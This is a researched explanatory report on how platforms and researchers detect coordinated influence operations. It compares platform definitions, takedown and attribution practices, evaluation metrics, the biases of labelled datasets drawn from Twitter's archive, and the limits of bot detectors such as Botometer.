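# Detecting influence operations on social platforms: content classifiers, coordination analysis and the problem of scale

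## What counts as coordinated inauthentic behaviour?

An influence operation is an organised, deceptive effort to sway public discussion. On social platforms it is usually a network of accounts that push a message while hiding who runs them. Governments, domestic political groups and commercial firms all run such operations. Since Russia's Internet Research Agency used fake accounts to meddle in the 2016 US presidential election, platforms and academic researchers have developed several ways of finding influence operations. Investigators trace networks by hand. Some programs look for automated accounts or for accounts that act alike, and others learn to recognise the posts of known operations. A common claim is that programs trained on the content of posts find more than programs that search for coordination without labelled examples, and that they do so across a whole platform. Any test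 of that claim depends on what counts as an operation, and the people who look for operations disagree about that.

A recent dispute shows how a government and a platform can disagree about what counts. In the weeks before Taiwan's local elections of 28 November 2026, Taiwanese officials flagged nearly 2,700 accounts on Threads, Meta's text-based platform, as a suspected Chinese operation, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026). Almost all the accounts were less than four months old. One government report sorted 2,400 of them into 27 clusters with similar Chinese names and different numerical IDs, a sign that someone had created them in batches. An official described accounts that posed as ordinary Taiwanese and posted about fortune-telling, then began attacking the government and declared that they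 would give up voting. Meta removed the accounts, many of which its systems had already disabled, but its spokesperson called them "low-quality fake accounts" and said that none had posted about the election and most had no followers. Both sides thought the accounts were fake, but they disagreed on whether the accounts were an influence operation and on what they had posted. Outsiders can hardly check the posts once the accounts are gone.

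### Operations, bots, trolls and sockpuppets

Not every definition requires deception. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Coordinated Influence Operations* uses the Carnegie Endowment's definition, "organized attempts to achieve a specific effect among a target audience", which would also cover an open public health campaign. Facebook's 2021 definition, "coordinated efforts to manipulate or corrupt public debate for a strategic goal", is closer to the sense that matters for detection (quoted in Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior*, 2021). Many academic papers use "information operation" to mean the same thing.

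Writers on this subject often conflate bots, trolls and sockpuppets. A bot is an account run by software. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2026) uses "troll" for an account that is run by a person and joins in collective disruption or deception. A sockpuppet is an account whose operator poses as an invented person. One operator may run dozens of sockpuppets that appear to be strangers to one another. The Threads accounts that posed as Taiwanese fortune-telling enthusiasts would be sockpuppets whether a person or a program wrote their posts.

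None of these terms implies an influence operation. A bot may post weather warnings, and a restaurant owner with no political aim may use a second account, a sockpuppet, to praise the food. Finding bots is therefore not enough to identify an influence operation, though some of them may belong to one.

### Where the platforms draw the line

François and the legal scholar evelyn douek, in *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting*, trace the platforms' policies to public and regulatory pressure after the revelations about 2016. Facebook introduced the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" in July 2018, while announcing further action against the Internet Research Agency. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, told douek that the company had meant to say "activity" instead of "behaviour" but wanted to avoid the initials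 CIA, according to douek's Slate article *What is coordinated inauthentic behavior on social media?* (2020).

Facebook's first definition, from later in 2018, covered groups of pages or people who work together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. In October 2019 Facebook replaced it with one covering several accounts, pages, groups or events "working in concert" to mislead people or Facebook itself, "where the use of fake accounts is central to the operation". The new definition added deception of the company but excluded networks of real people using their real names, however misleading their conduct.

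Nathaniel Gleicher, then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, wrote in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) that most of what these campaigns share is not provably false and would be acceptable political speech if authentic users shared it. Facebook therefore acts on behaviour, not on what the actors say or who they are. However, according to the same post, it reserved its broadest penalties for foreign actors and governments. Under the 2019 rules, the actor's identity thus determined how much Facebook removed, though not whether a network had broken the rules.

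Facebook treated plain "inauthentic behaviour" as a lesser offence than coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Its main aim is to push content to more people, as Facebook's *Inauthentic Behavior Report October 2020* (2020) explains, while coordinated inauthentic behaviour requires fake accounts to be central to a deception about identity. The lesser offence is far more common. *Removing Additional Inauthentic Activity from Facebook* (Gleicher and Rodriguez, 2018) reports that most of the inauthentic activity on Facebook was spam with a financial motive, so a search for groups of fake accounts will mostly find spammers. By contrast, Meta (2026) counts 200 networks of coordinated inauthentic behaviour removed since 2017.

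Meta has since rewritten the definition again. Its current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, uses the term for "particularly sophisticated" deception in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. Meta has dropped an earlier requirement that operators "primarily seek to manipulate public debate". A sophisticated network could now qualify without any political aim, and a crude political one might not. This makes the phrase "low-quality" in Meta's reply to Taiwan somewhat more significant.

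Other companies settled on different tests, which Mannocci and colleagues collect in their survey of 125 papers.

| Platform and year | Term | What the definition turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2018 | Information operation | Reliable attribution of the manipulation to a government or state-linked actor |
| Twitter, 2021 | Coordinated harmful activity | Harm on and off Twitter from a group, movement or campaign |
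| Reddit, 2022 | Content manipulation | Artificial promotion of content, including spam and vote manipulation |
| TikTok, 2023 | Covert influence operation | Accounts that together mislead people or TikTok's systems and try to influence public discussion |

Twitter's 2018 test is the hardest for outsiders to apply, because it depends on knowing who is behind the accounts. A domestic party's sockpuppets would not count unless somebody could tie them to a state. Reddit's test has no such requirement and covers ordinary spammers. TikTok's is closest to Meta's, but it still includes the aim of influencing public discussion, which Meta has removed. Google uses the term "coordinated influence operations" without defining it.

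These differences affect research, because academics usually take their examples of offending accounts from takedowns, in which a platform removes a network it has tied to an operation. A detector trained on Twitter's takedowns learns what state-linked manipulation looked like on that platform, and there is no reason to expect it to work equally well on what TikTok or Reddit would remove.

### Tulsa and Spamouflage

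In June 2020, young people on TikTok tried to spoil a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa, Oklahoma, by reserving tickets they didn't intend to use, with the aim of leaving thousands of seats empty. The campaign began with a video by a grandmother in Iowa. Participants deleted their videos after a day or two to hide the plan, and told one another how to get a Google Voice phone number to register under false details. The fire marshal's office counted just under 6,200 people in the 19,000-seat arena, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How teens used TikTok to troll Donald Trump's Tulsa rally*. Mannocci and colleagues go too far in crediting the prank with the empty seats, because nobody could know its effect without seeing every ticket request, as Anchorage Daily News' *Did TikTokers and K-pop fans foil Trump's Tulsa rally?* (2020) pointed out at the time.

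The prank was coordinated and, in the everyday sense, inauthentic. Yet Facebook's head of security said it would not have met the company's definition, because the participants had not used fake accounts and had misled people off the platform rather than Facebook's own users. In Slate, douek asked what would have happened if QAnon followers had done the same to a Biden rally, or young Russians to anti-lockdown protests. Facebook's stated reasons should lead to the same answer in those cases, provided the accounts were real. But douek doubted that the public would react the same way, and she had grounds to doubt the platforms' consistency too.

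The journalist Judd Legum found 14 large, supposedly independent Facebook pages that sent readers to the Daily Wire, a conservative site, by publishing the same articles at the same time with the same text. Facebook declined to call this coordinated inauthentic behaviour because the accounts were not fake, though it later conceded that the pages had broken its rules on branded content. A few months afterwards, Facebook and Twitter both suspended some accounts belonging to teenagers in Phoenix whom an affiliate of the youth organisation Turning Point USA had paid to post identical political messages, according to *Evidence of a coordinated network amplifying inauthentic narratives* from CNetS, a research centre at Indiana University. A program that searches for accounts posting the same text would flag both networks, but if a researcher scored it against Facebook's decisions, the Daily Wire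 pages would count as a false positive.

Platforms have disagreed over how to classify Spamouflage, a propaganda effort that supports the Chinese government across many sites and targeted Hong Kong's pro-democracy movement early on. Google classed it as a coordinated influence operation and Twitter as an information operation. In an October 2019 security report, Reddit recognised the posts as poor and one-sided but did not treat them as a breach of its rules. In August 2023 Meta removed 7,704 Facebook accounts and 954 pages belonging to the campaign. Meta called it the largest known covert operation to span several platforms, with activity on more than 50 of them and links to Chinese law enforcement, according to The Hill's *Meta says it disrupted 'largest known cross-platform' China-linked disinformation campaign*. Meta also judged it "large and noisy" but largely ineffective, according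 to DW's *Meta uncovers world's 'largest' spam campaign to boost China* (2023).

Reddit's position is more reasonable than it looks, because a network can be fake and political without persuading anyone. Whether a platform should act against such a network is a question about harm, which Facebook's 2019 definition does not address.

### Authenticity and harm are separate questions

Mannocci and colleagues build their own account of coordination on this separation. Authenticity concerns whether the actors present themselves truthfully. Harmfulness concerns the consequences of what they do. The two vary independently, so four combinations are possible:

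- State-backed trolls who spread disinformation are inauthentic and harmful.
- Hate groups that openly organise racist campaigns are authentic and harmful.
- Fan communities, and public bodies that spread information together in an emergency, are authentic and harmless.
- Protesters in the Arab Spring who hid their names from the security services were inauthentic and, in the survey's judgement, harmless.

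A rule that covered only fake accounts would miss the hate groups and might catch the protesters. Meta dealt with the first problem in 2021 by adding separate rules, including one on "coordinated social harm" by networks of mostly genuine users. The second problem has no similarly simple fix. Whether an account is authentic is a matter of fact, even if the platform holds most of the evidence, but whether a campaign is harmful depends partly on who is judging. Mannocci and colleagues acknowledge that people see a boycott as an attack or as legitimate activism depending on whether they are its target or its supporters.

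Academic researchers have mostly avoided both questions by defining coordination through what they can measure. Among the definitions in the survey, one group looks for "unexpected, suspicious, or exceptional similarity" between users, another for a "surprising lack of independence", and a third for users who take the same actions within minutes of one another. All of these definitions depend on a comparison with how independent users would behave. The field has no agreed statistical model of that behaviour, so it is unclear how much similarity should count as surprising. Fans of the same singer, for example, can post the same hashtag on the same evening without any plan.

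It makes sense to start from similarity because actors can hide their intentions and identities, but their posts and shares are visible. Mannocci and colleagues therefore split the work into two steps. Detection takes a set of users and their recorded actions and returns the groups that appear coordinated. Characterisation then gathers evidence on who those groups are and what they want, for example by estimating how many of their members are bots. The second step is needed to tell an influence operation from a fan club, because detection alone only finds coordination.

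### Which signal, and with or without labels

Detection methods differ in the evidence they use. A content feature is a measurable property of what an account posts, such as its words, hashtags, links or message length. A behavioural feature is a measurable property of how the account acts, such as the hours it posts or its mix of original posts and replies. In the Taiwanese case, the fact that accounts were created in batches is behavioural evidence, and the message that voting is pointless is content evidence.

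Platforms use behaviour to define what breaks their rules, but that does not settle whether behaviour or content is better evidence for detecting an operation. A repeated slogan may still reveal an operation's accounts, even though the slogan itself is permitted.

Methods also differ in whether they learn from labelled examples. A supervised method learns to distinguish an operation's accounts or posts from ordinary ones, using examples that people have already labelled. The ordinary examples come from control accounts, which ideally discussed the same topics at the same time as the operation. An unsupervised method searches for unusual patterns or groups without labelled examples. Its standard tool is the coordination network, a graph that connects accounts that did the same things and weights each connection by how similar their actions were. These connections are based on co-actions, in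 which two accounts do the same thing to the same item, such as sharing the same URL.

Some supervised methods use content and others use behaviour, and the same is true of unsupervised methods. A content classifier is supervised and uses the content of posts, but a supervised method can also learn only from their timing. Unsupervised coordination detection can use content as well as behaviour. For example, Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, link accounts that post in sync, and also accounts that write similar captions, reuse the same footage or use the same hashtags in the same order.

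Content classifiers and unsupervised coordination detection differ both in the evidence they use and in whether they learn from labelled accounts, so a claim that one beats the other is hard to interpret. If a classifier trained on the words of known operations finds more accounts than a network built from shared links, the words may be better evidence, or the labels may explain the gap and a supervised method using only timing might have done as well. To separate these explanations, a researcher has to hold one factor constant, for instance by training two classifiers on the same labelled accounts, one with content features and one with behavioural features. Scale also matters, because a result on a few thousand chosen accounts may not hold on a platform with hundreds of millions.

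### How to read the scores

Suppose a researcher examines 1,000 accounts, of which 100 are part of an operation. The base rate, the share of examined accounts that are part of the operation, is 10%. A detector flags 80 accounts, 60 of which are part of the operation.

Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are guilty, here 60 out of 80, or 0.75. Recall is the share of guilty accounts that the detector flags, here 60 out of 100, or 0.60. Either is easy to raise if the other is allowed to fall. A detector that flags all 1,000 accounts has perfect recall but a precision of only 0.10.

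The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean for the first detector is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35, or about 0.67. For the one that flags everybody it is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be a misleadingly high 0.55. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers.

Many papers report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. The first detector leaves 920 accounts unflagged, 880 of them correctly, so its F1 on ordinary accounts is about 0.97. Its F1 on the accounts it is meant to find is 0.67, and averaging the two gives a macro-F1 of 0.82. One paper's F1 therefore can't be compared directly with another's macro-F1.

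All these figures depend on the threshold the researcher sets for flagging an account. The area under the precision-recall curve avoids that choice. The detector ranks every account by suspicion, and the researcher works down the list, recording precision as recall rises. Suppose the detector ranks five accounts, and the two that belong to an influence operation come first and third. Precision is 1 out of 1 at the first of these accounts and 2 out of 3 at the second. The usual estimate of the area is the average of those two values, about 0.83, where a perfect ranking would score 1.

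Random guessing gives an area under the precision-recall curve roughly equal to the share of accounts that are inauthentic, so the same score can be poor or impressive. An area of 0.5 is no better than chance in a sample where half the accounts are inauthentic, but 500 times better than chance where one in a thousand is. Research samples are often close to the first case and whole platforms closer to the second. Precision falls as inauthentic accounts become rarer, even if the detector stays the same.

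## How do platforms find operations, and what do outsiders get to see?

To compute a detector's precision or recall, a researcher needs a list of accounts that belonged to an operation. Platforms compile nearly all of these lists, using evidence that outsiders cannot inspect. Academic tests of detectors therefore depend on what the platforms' investigators noticed and chose to publish.

### From a tip to a takedown

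An investigation begins with a lead, often from outside the company. *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms* (DiResta, Cryst and colleagues, 2022) covers six networks that Twitter had removed by late October 2022. An industry partner had tipped Twitter off about one of them, government partners had flagged another, and the cybersecurity company Mandiant had already described a third.

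Journalists supply leads too. In 2026 the news site The Redoubt looked into Comra, an "anti-imperialist" media outlet with more than 150,000 followers, and found personnel and other ties to Russia, Iran and the Russian paramilitary group Wagner. It gave its findings to Meta, Google and TikTok, and all three removed Comra, as Davis (2026) recounts in *The new face of foreign influence?*

Platforms do not act on every tip. *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026) describes 15 tips that a US State Department office sent to the Election Integrity Partnership, a research coalition, during the 2020 election. The partnership thought nine of them worth raising with a platform, and the platforms ignored some of what it sent. DiResta helped run the partnership and was defending it against accusations of censorship, so her account is not neutral, but she links to the full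 documents.

Other leads come from a platform's own software. Meta's systems had already disabled many of the Threads accounts that Taiwan reported in November 2026.

Once investigators have one suspicious account, they look for others with the same operator. They use private signals, which only the platform records: IP addresses (the network addresses from which devices connect), login patterns, device information and connections among accounts. For example, if the phone that logs into an account posing as a Texas voter also logs into 30 other accounts, investigators have reason to suspect all 31. Outsiders can read the same posts, but they can't see that the accounts share a phone.

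A shared phone is stronger evidence that accounts are connected than a shared IP address. Everyone in an office or a university dormitory may share an IP address, and so may thousands of unrelated customers of a virtual private network (VPN), a service that hides where a user is connecting from. Investigators therefore have to decide how much overlap is enough to link accounts, and outsiders seldom learn what standard they used.

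Each platform can also observe only the activity on its own service. One of the six networks included 10Votes81, an account that posed as a progressive advocacy group. Its public page of links led DiResta and colleagues to profiles on YouTube, Instagram and TikTok, and they also found what appeared to be its Reddit account. YouTube and Instagram had already deactivated its profiles, but the TikTok and Reddit accounts were still active in late October. Another network, with only three Twitter accounts, overlapped with one that Facebook had removed in September. One of its tweets was nearly identical to a Facebook post that appeared about 19 hours later.

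A platform can remove a network without naming who ran it. Twitter took down all six networks under its policy on platform manipulation and spam, which concerns what accounts do. Platforms choose separately whether to publish anything about a removal.

### What private signals establish about attribution

Attributing an operation means working out where the operators are, who they are, who pays or directs them, and what they want. Private signals mostly help with location. According to DiResta, they might convince Twitter that a network was operating from China without showing who ran it or whether the Chinese government directed it. A ministry, a contractor and a group of patriotic volunteers could all log in from the same city.

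Even a network's location can be doubtful. The locations users had entered and some of Twitter's technical indicators suggested that all six networks were in the United States. Other indicators pointed to China for three and Iran for the other three, one of which also showed signs of being in Israel. DiResta and colleagues warn that a sophisticated operator can manipulate such signals, and that location is not concrete evidence of state involvement.

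Analysts without private signals have to rely on style, topics and resemblance to earlier operations. The three-account network posed as left-leaning Floridians, and one of them wrote, "I'm a family of the victims in previous gun shooting." The mistake is a reason to doubt that the writer was a native English speaker, but many real Floridians aren't native speakers either. Mandiant judged, with low confidence, that the network it had described was "in support of Iranian political interests". That judgement is about who benefits from the network and leaves open who ran it.

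Evidence about sponsorship usually has to come from sources other than device logs, such as staff records, payments or company ownership. The Redoubt had evidence of this kind about Comra. Comra refused to disclose its backers or its funding and accused the companies of censorship. TikTok also decided that Comra's content broke European Union rules but would not say which ones, so readers can't judge its reasoning, though they can judge The Redoubt's reporting.

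### Effort and effect in the 2022 networks

Together the six networks posted 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333 (84%) received no likes. These figures varied widely between the networks.

| Network | Accounts | Tweets | Signs of location besides the US | How most accounts presented themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-China | 1,872 | 310,043 | Hong Kong, Singapore | Supporters of China |
| Conservative | 22 | 255,604 | China | Right-wing Americans |
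| EvenPolitics | 37 | 109,410 | Iran | Liberal Americans |
| Follow Back Resistance | 16 | 24,579 | Iran, Israel | Liberal Americans |
| 10Votes | 5 | 5,832 | Iran | A progressive group and a Trump supporter |
| Florida anti-Rubio | 3 | 396 | China | Left-leaning Floridians |

The Follow Back Resistance network produced 3% of the tweets but collected 1,359,772 likes, about 55 per tweet. It had joined a community of Trump opponents who agreed to follow one another back, and one of its accounts, posing as a woman called Alicia Smith, gained 24,319 followers. The pro-China network had 96% of the accounts. A detector that found all of those accounts and no others would have a recall of 0.96 but would miss the 16 accounts with the largest known audience.

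Likes are an imperfect measure of effect. On Twitter, a like on a retweet goes to the original author, so some of the tweets with no likes may be retweets. One account in the conservative network retweeted more than 300 posts a day. Tweets can also have effects off the platform. The most popular tweet by 10Votes81 had 612 engagements, yet a candidate for county commissioner in Texas shared its endorsement on Facebook, and a local television station quoted one of its tweets.

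None of this shows that anybody changed their mind or vote. DiResta and colleagues concluded that the networks had drawn little engagement and that genuine Americans dominated the conversations the networks tried to enter. In a later essay, DiResta makes the general point that evidence of an operation's effort is not evidence of its impact.

### Twitter's archive

Outsiders could analyse the six networks because Twitter gave researchers the data. Since October 2018 it had been publishing the tweets, media and account information from operations it removed. Between 2019 and 2024 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group where DiResta worked, published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations on various platforms. Twitter released the 2022 networks to an approved group, the Twitter Moderation Research Consortium, on 26 October, the day before Elon Musk bought the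 company.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of inter-state coordination amongst state-backed information operations*, assembled the archive's releases covering activity from 2007 to 2021 and counted 23 operations, 84,262 accounts and about 120 million tweets. China accounted for 31,119 of the accounts, and operations tied to Saudi Arabia for more than 32 million of the tweets.

Twitter included only networks it could link to a state, which made the archive more trustworthy but left out any network whose sponsor the company could not identify. The archive is also no longer public, though researchers who kept copies can still work on it.

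### How researchers chose the control accounts

Twitter's archive contained only offending accounts, so researchers had to find their own control accounts to train or test a detector. Earlier researchers had used random accounts, academics, members of the US Congress and the British Parliament, or people who followed at least five American politicians. These controls can make the task too easy, because a program may learn to tell politics from other subjects, or politicians from everyone else, without learning to detect deception.

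Seckin, Pote and colleagues (2024), in *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations*, built the most extensive replacement. They do not name the platform, because it has withdrawn its data, but their description fits Twitter. The collection pairs 26 campaigns, which the platform attributed to 16 state actors, with more than 13 million posts by about 303,000 control accounts.

Seckin and colleagues chose control accounts separately for each campaign. They listed every hashtag the operation's accounts had used, with the dates, and took as candidates other accounts that had used the same hashtag on the same date. From each control account they collected up to 100 posts from that day, including posts on other subjects. The resulting files contain the text, times, links and account details, along with the name of the app that sent each post, which some detectors use as a signal. To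 protect privacy, the team replaced usernames and links with codes, so a researcher can see that two accounts shared the same link but not where it led.

This method is sensible and much better than comparing trolls with members of parliament, but the match is looser than it sounds. In the median campaign, the controls used 31% of the operation's hashtags and were present on 44% of the days when it posted. In one Iranian campaign, they used 3% of the hashtags.

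A bigger problem is that the data cover different amounts of each account's history. The archive holds an operation account's whole timeline, sometimes several years of it, but usually includes a control account only for the day or days when it used a matching hashtag. The campaign totals add up to about 20.7 million posts from 15,400 operation accounts, or some 1,300 each, while the controls average about 45. A classifier could separate many of the accounts just by counting posts, and its score would look like an ability to detect operations. Seckin and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and suggest selecting accounts that were active over similar periods. Readers of any result on these data should check whether the researchers did so.

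Operation accounts make up about 5% of the whole collection, but their share also varies enormously between campaigns. It is 39% in the campaign that Twitter tied to Egypt and the United Arab Emirates (240 operation accounts and 370 controls) and 0.15% in the Qatari one (29 and 19,481). Random guessing would give an area under the precision-recall curve of about 0.39 for the first campaign and 0.0015 for the second, so an average over all the campaigns mixes very easy problems with very hard ones.

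The 26 campaigns also don't represent the archive as a whole. They leave out some of the largest operations in Wang and colleagues' data, those tied to Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Serbia. Seckin and colleagues explain that limits on data collection and computing partly determined which campaigns they included. The most recent posts in the collection are from 2020.

### What the labels leave out

Only operations that Twitter caught, attributed and chose to publish carry the label "operation". A study's recall is therefore the share of caught accounts that a detector finds, and nobody knows what share of all operation accounts it finds. Operators who used separate devices and never repeated themselves are the least likely to be in the data, so a detector may do worse on them than its score suggests.

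The control label has the opposite fault, because it only means that Twitter did not tie the account to one of the published campaigns. Seckin and colleagues give the example of an operation that used the hashtag #crypto. A spammer promoting a cryptocurrency with that hashtag on the same day would enter the control group, and a program that correctly flagged the spammer's accounts as coordinated would score lower on precision. Flagging an undiscovered influence operation would also lower its score. Popular hashtags attract unusually active users, so the controls are not typical users. Operation accounts that never used a hashtag may have no proper counterparts among the controls.

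Labels apply to accounts, but many studies classify posts. Wang and colleagues assumed that everything a tagged account did was part of the operation. This is the simplest reading of the archive, but it can't be entirely right, because some operators hijack or buy old accounts whose earlier posts belonged to somebody else. Operators also post filler. Accounts in the conservative network of 2022 retweeted Lolly Daskal, an author who writes about leadership, 12,396 times, more often than they retweeted anyone else. A classifier trained on those tweets as examples of manipulation would learn to flag leadership advice.

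How Twitter found the accounts also matters for comparing methods. If investigators extended a network through shared devices, the labels are fairly independent of what the accounts wrote, and neither content classifiers nor coordination networks have an advantage. If they extended it by searching for copied text, every method that looks for copied text will do well because it repeats the search that produced the labels. Twitter's notes for researchers included some hints, such as the tip from an industry partner, but not the reasons for including each account.

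### Access since 2023

Collecting fresh data has become much harder. In 2023, X (formerly Twitter) withdrew the free version of its research API, which let programs request posts in bulk. The following year, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to follow public posts on its platforms. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes a growing gap between the demand for independent evidence and the means of producing it. As a result, hardly anyone outside the companies can repeat the Seckin procedure on an influence campaign from 2025 or 2026.

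The main legal remedy is the European Union's Digital Services Act, which puts its heaviest duties on online platforms that reach at least 10% of the EU's population. Reddit, where 10Votes had been active, joined that group only in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Article 40 of the law gives researchers two ways to access data.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers apply directly to the platform for publicly available data. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data and take only what they need to study "systemic risks" (European Commission, 2025). These risks include harm to elections, but the law covers risks in the EU, so a request to study an operation aimed only at Taiwan would be difficult to justify.

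To get data that are not public, researchers need "vetted" status, for which they must also belong to a research institution and apply through national regulators. This route opened on 29 October 2025, according to RPC's *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules* (2026). Applicants must first consider whether public data would be enough, according to the Irish regulator's page *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. By 19 May 2026 the regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The Commission named illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features as typical subjects, but not influence operations. Platforms have the strongest privacy grounds for withholding login and device records, which would help most with attribution.

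The right to request public posts has some force, since the European Commission has fined X in its first decision against a company for breaking the Digital Services Act. But that right does not restore an archive of removed accounts. The act also requires the largest platforms to publish yearly risk assessments and audits. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes these documents as legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. Scott and Jahangir built a search tool to help people use them. The documents cover how a company manages its risks, so they are no substitute for the posts of a removed network.

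It is unclear how many platforms still report individual takedowns regularly. Meta has published a running total of the networks it has removed, and AI companies now also issue reports. OpenAI's June 2026 report, covered in Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026), described a China-linked campaign about American data centres. On 27 August 2026, X published what DiResta calls its first public takedown in years. X said it had identified a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy, and that it suspends accounts that break its authenticity rules.

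The announcement left out nearly everything a researcher would need. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* pointed out that X gave no details of the operators, their ties to China, the reach of the posts or what the other 199,800 accounts were doing. X also didn't name any of the accounts.

Darren Linvill, who co-directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, tried to check X's announcement by searching for "capacityauction", an obscure hashtag visible in its screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it, and at least 59 of the accounts had received no engagement, according to Stan (2026), in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*. X had apparently suspended the accounts months before it told the public about them, in an announcement that drew 3.2 million views.

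Linvill called the affair a "non-story". His evidence supports that for the accounts he found, but a search for one hashtag cannot show what the rest of the 200,000 accounts did. He could check X's claim only because Clemson runs a platform that keeps data from suspended X accounts.

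## Can operations be found by looking for bots?

X described the 200,000 accounts that it announced in August 2026 as a bot farm, and many people picture influence operations as bot farms. Operations have good reasons to use bots, which post faster than people, cost little and let one operator make a message look popular. If automated accounts differ visibly from ordinary ones, a program that recognises them might lead to the operation behind them. Researchers have been building such programs, called bot detectors, for more than a decade.

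### How bots amplify a message

Amplification means making a message look more popular than it is. The crudest method is mass reposting, in which a script makes hundreds of accounts share the same post. *Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022) describes several others. Bots pose as followers to make an account look important, and they follow and promote one another. Some reply to popular users when a story has only begun to spread, because those users might pass it on. All these methods raise the counts of followers, likes and shares that readers take as signs of genuine interest. An operation can also buy fake followers from online markets instead of running the bots itself.

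Bots can also push a slogan into a platform's list of trending topics. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023) describes how this worked in Turkey. A group of accounts posted tweets containing the slogan in bulk, usually within a minute, and deleted them before the slogan reached the list. Users then saw a trend but little sign of the accounts that had started it. Twitter suspended large numbers of these accounts six times from 2018, and the operators replaced them with older, dormant ones.

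Some operations use bots mainly to get links past a platform's filters. The Russian campaign Doppelganger copies the websites of real newspapers, including Der Spiegel. Facebook and X blocked the addresses of many of these copies, so the campaign's bots post meaningless-looking links that redirect readers to the copies, according to Correctiv's *Inside Doppelganger* (2024).

### From an account to a bot score

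The best-known detector is Botometer, which the Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe) at Indiana University launched in 2014. It is a supervised method, and its fourth version worked as follows:

1. The developers collected accounts that somebody had already labelled as bots or humans. They used 14 datasets, which included hand-labelled accounts, celebrities and fake followers that researchers had bought.
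2. For each account that a user wanted to check, the program fetched the 200 most recent tweets and other people's tweets mentioning the account.
3. It turned this material into more than 1,000 features. Some described the profile, such as the age of the account, and others its network, the timing of its posts, its language or its emotional tone.
4. A random forest, a model made of many simple rules learned from the labelled accounts, processed the features. Each rule gave a vote for "bot" or "human", and the votes produced a score between 0 and 1. Version 4 combined several forests, one for each type of bot and one for humans.

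Botometer used both content and behavioural features, so its results cannot show which kind of evidence works better.

An account with a score of 0.7 looks more like the labelled bots than one with a score of 0.3, but this does not mean it has a 70% chance of being a bot. In an example from Yang and colleagues, about 10% of accounts scoring above 0.96 are human. Even that estimate depends on an assumption about how common bots are on Twitter.

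Researchers usually need to classify each account as a bot or not, so they choose a cut-off score, and the choice can reverse a finding. Yang and colleagues collected 2,000 tweets about each of two cryptocurrencies and another 2,000 about Apple's shares. With a cut-off of 0.5, likely bots had posted a larger share of the cryptocurrency tweets than of the Apple tweets, but with a cut-off of 0.7 the reverse was true. Most studies use 0.5, but Pew Research Center's *Bots in the Twittersphere* (2018) used 0.43, which gave the best accuracy on 206 hand-coded accounts.

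*The Niche Connectivity Paradox* (2025), a study of vaccine hesitancy, removed every account that scored above 0.5 because the scores showed a natural break there. But Yang and colleagues explain that the design of version 4 tends to push scores towards two peaks. The break is therefore poor evidence that the accounts themselves fall into two clear groups.

Botometer can no longer check an account as it is today. Elmas (2026) analysed its logs of about 251 million queries between September 2020 and June 2023 in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*. Checks by ordinary users fell from about 520 a day in June 2023 to zero by early July, as Twitter tightened access to its data. The observatory revived the service in 2024 as Botometer X, which supplies scores calculated from data collected before June 2023, according to OSoMe's *Botometer X Python API*. Those scores come from a simpler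 model that uses only profile information. Users can calculate new scores if they supply the data themselves, according to Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api*, but few outsiders can still collect such data in bulk. Accounts opened in 2024 or later have no archived score.

### Why detectors fail on new data

Version 4 of Botometer scored 0.99 on its own labelled data. The score measures how reliably a detector ranks a bot above a human, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Yang and colleagues expected similar accuracy on other accounts that resemble the training data, but warned that it might be lower on other kinds of accounts.

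Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, asked why bot detectors do so well on their own data. For 11 public datasets of labelled Twitter accounts, they replaced the complex models with chains of one to four yes/no questions. Ten of the datasets had a published result for comparison, and on seven of those the chains came within five percentage points of the best reported accuracy.

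The questions reflected how researchers had gathered the accounts. In a popular dataset called cresci-2017, asking only whether an account had used the word "earthquake" classified 98% of accounts correctly, because the human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters that had contacted people who tweeted that word. In twibot-2020, the best single question was whether Twitter had verified the account. That dataset was collected by starting from well-known users, and every verified account was automatically labelled as human.

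Hays and colleagues then trained random forests on all but one of the datasets and tested them on the one left out. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bots and the share of humans that a model labels correctly. Random guessing scores 0.5 on this measure.

| Dataset | How researchers found the accounts | Balanced accuracy of short rules trained on this dataset | Balanced accuracy of forests trained on the other datasets |
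|---|---|---|---|
| cresci-2017 | Spam accounts, bought followers and people who tweeted "earthquake" | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| midterm-2018 | Users of hashtags about the US midterms | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| caverlee-2011 | Decoy accounts that attracted spammers | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| stock-2018 | Accounts posting about particular shares | 0.80 | 0.56 |
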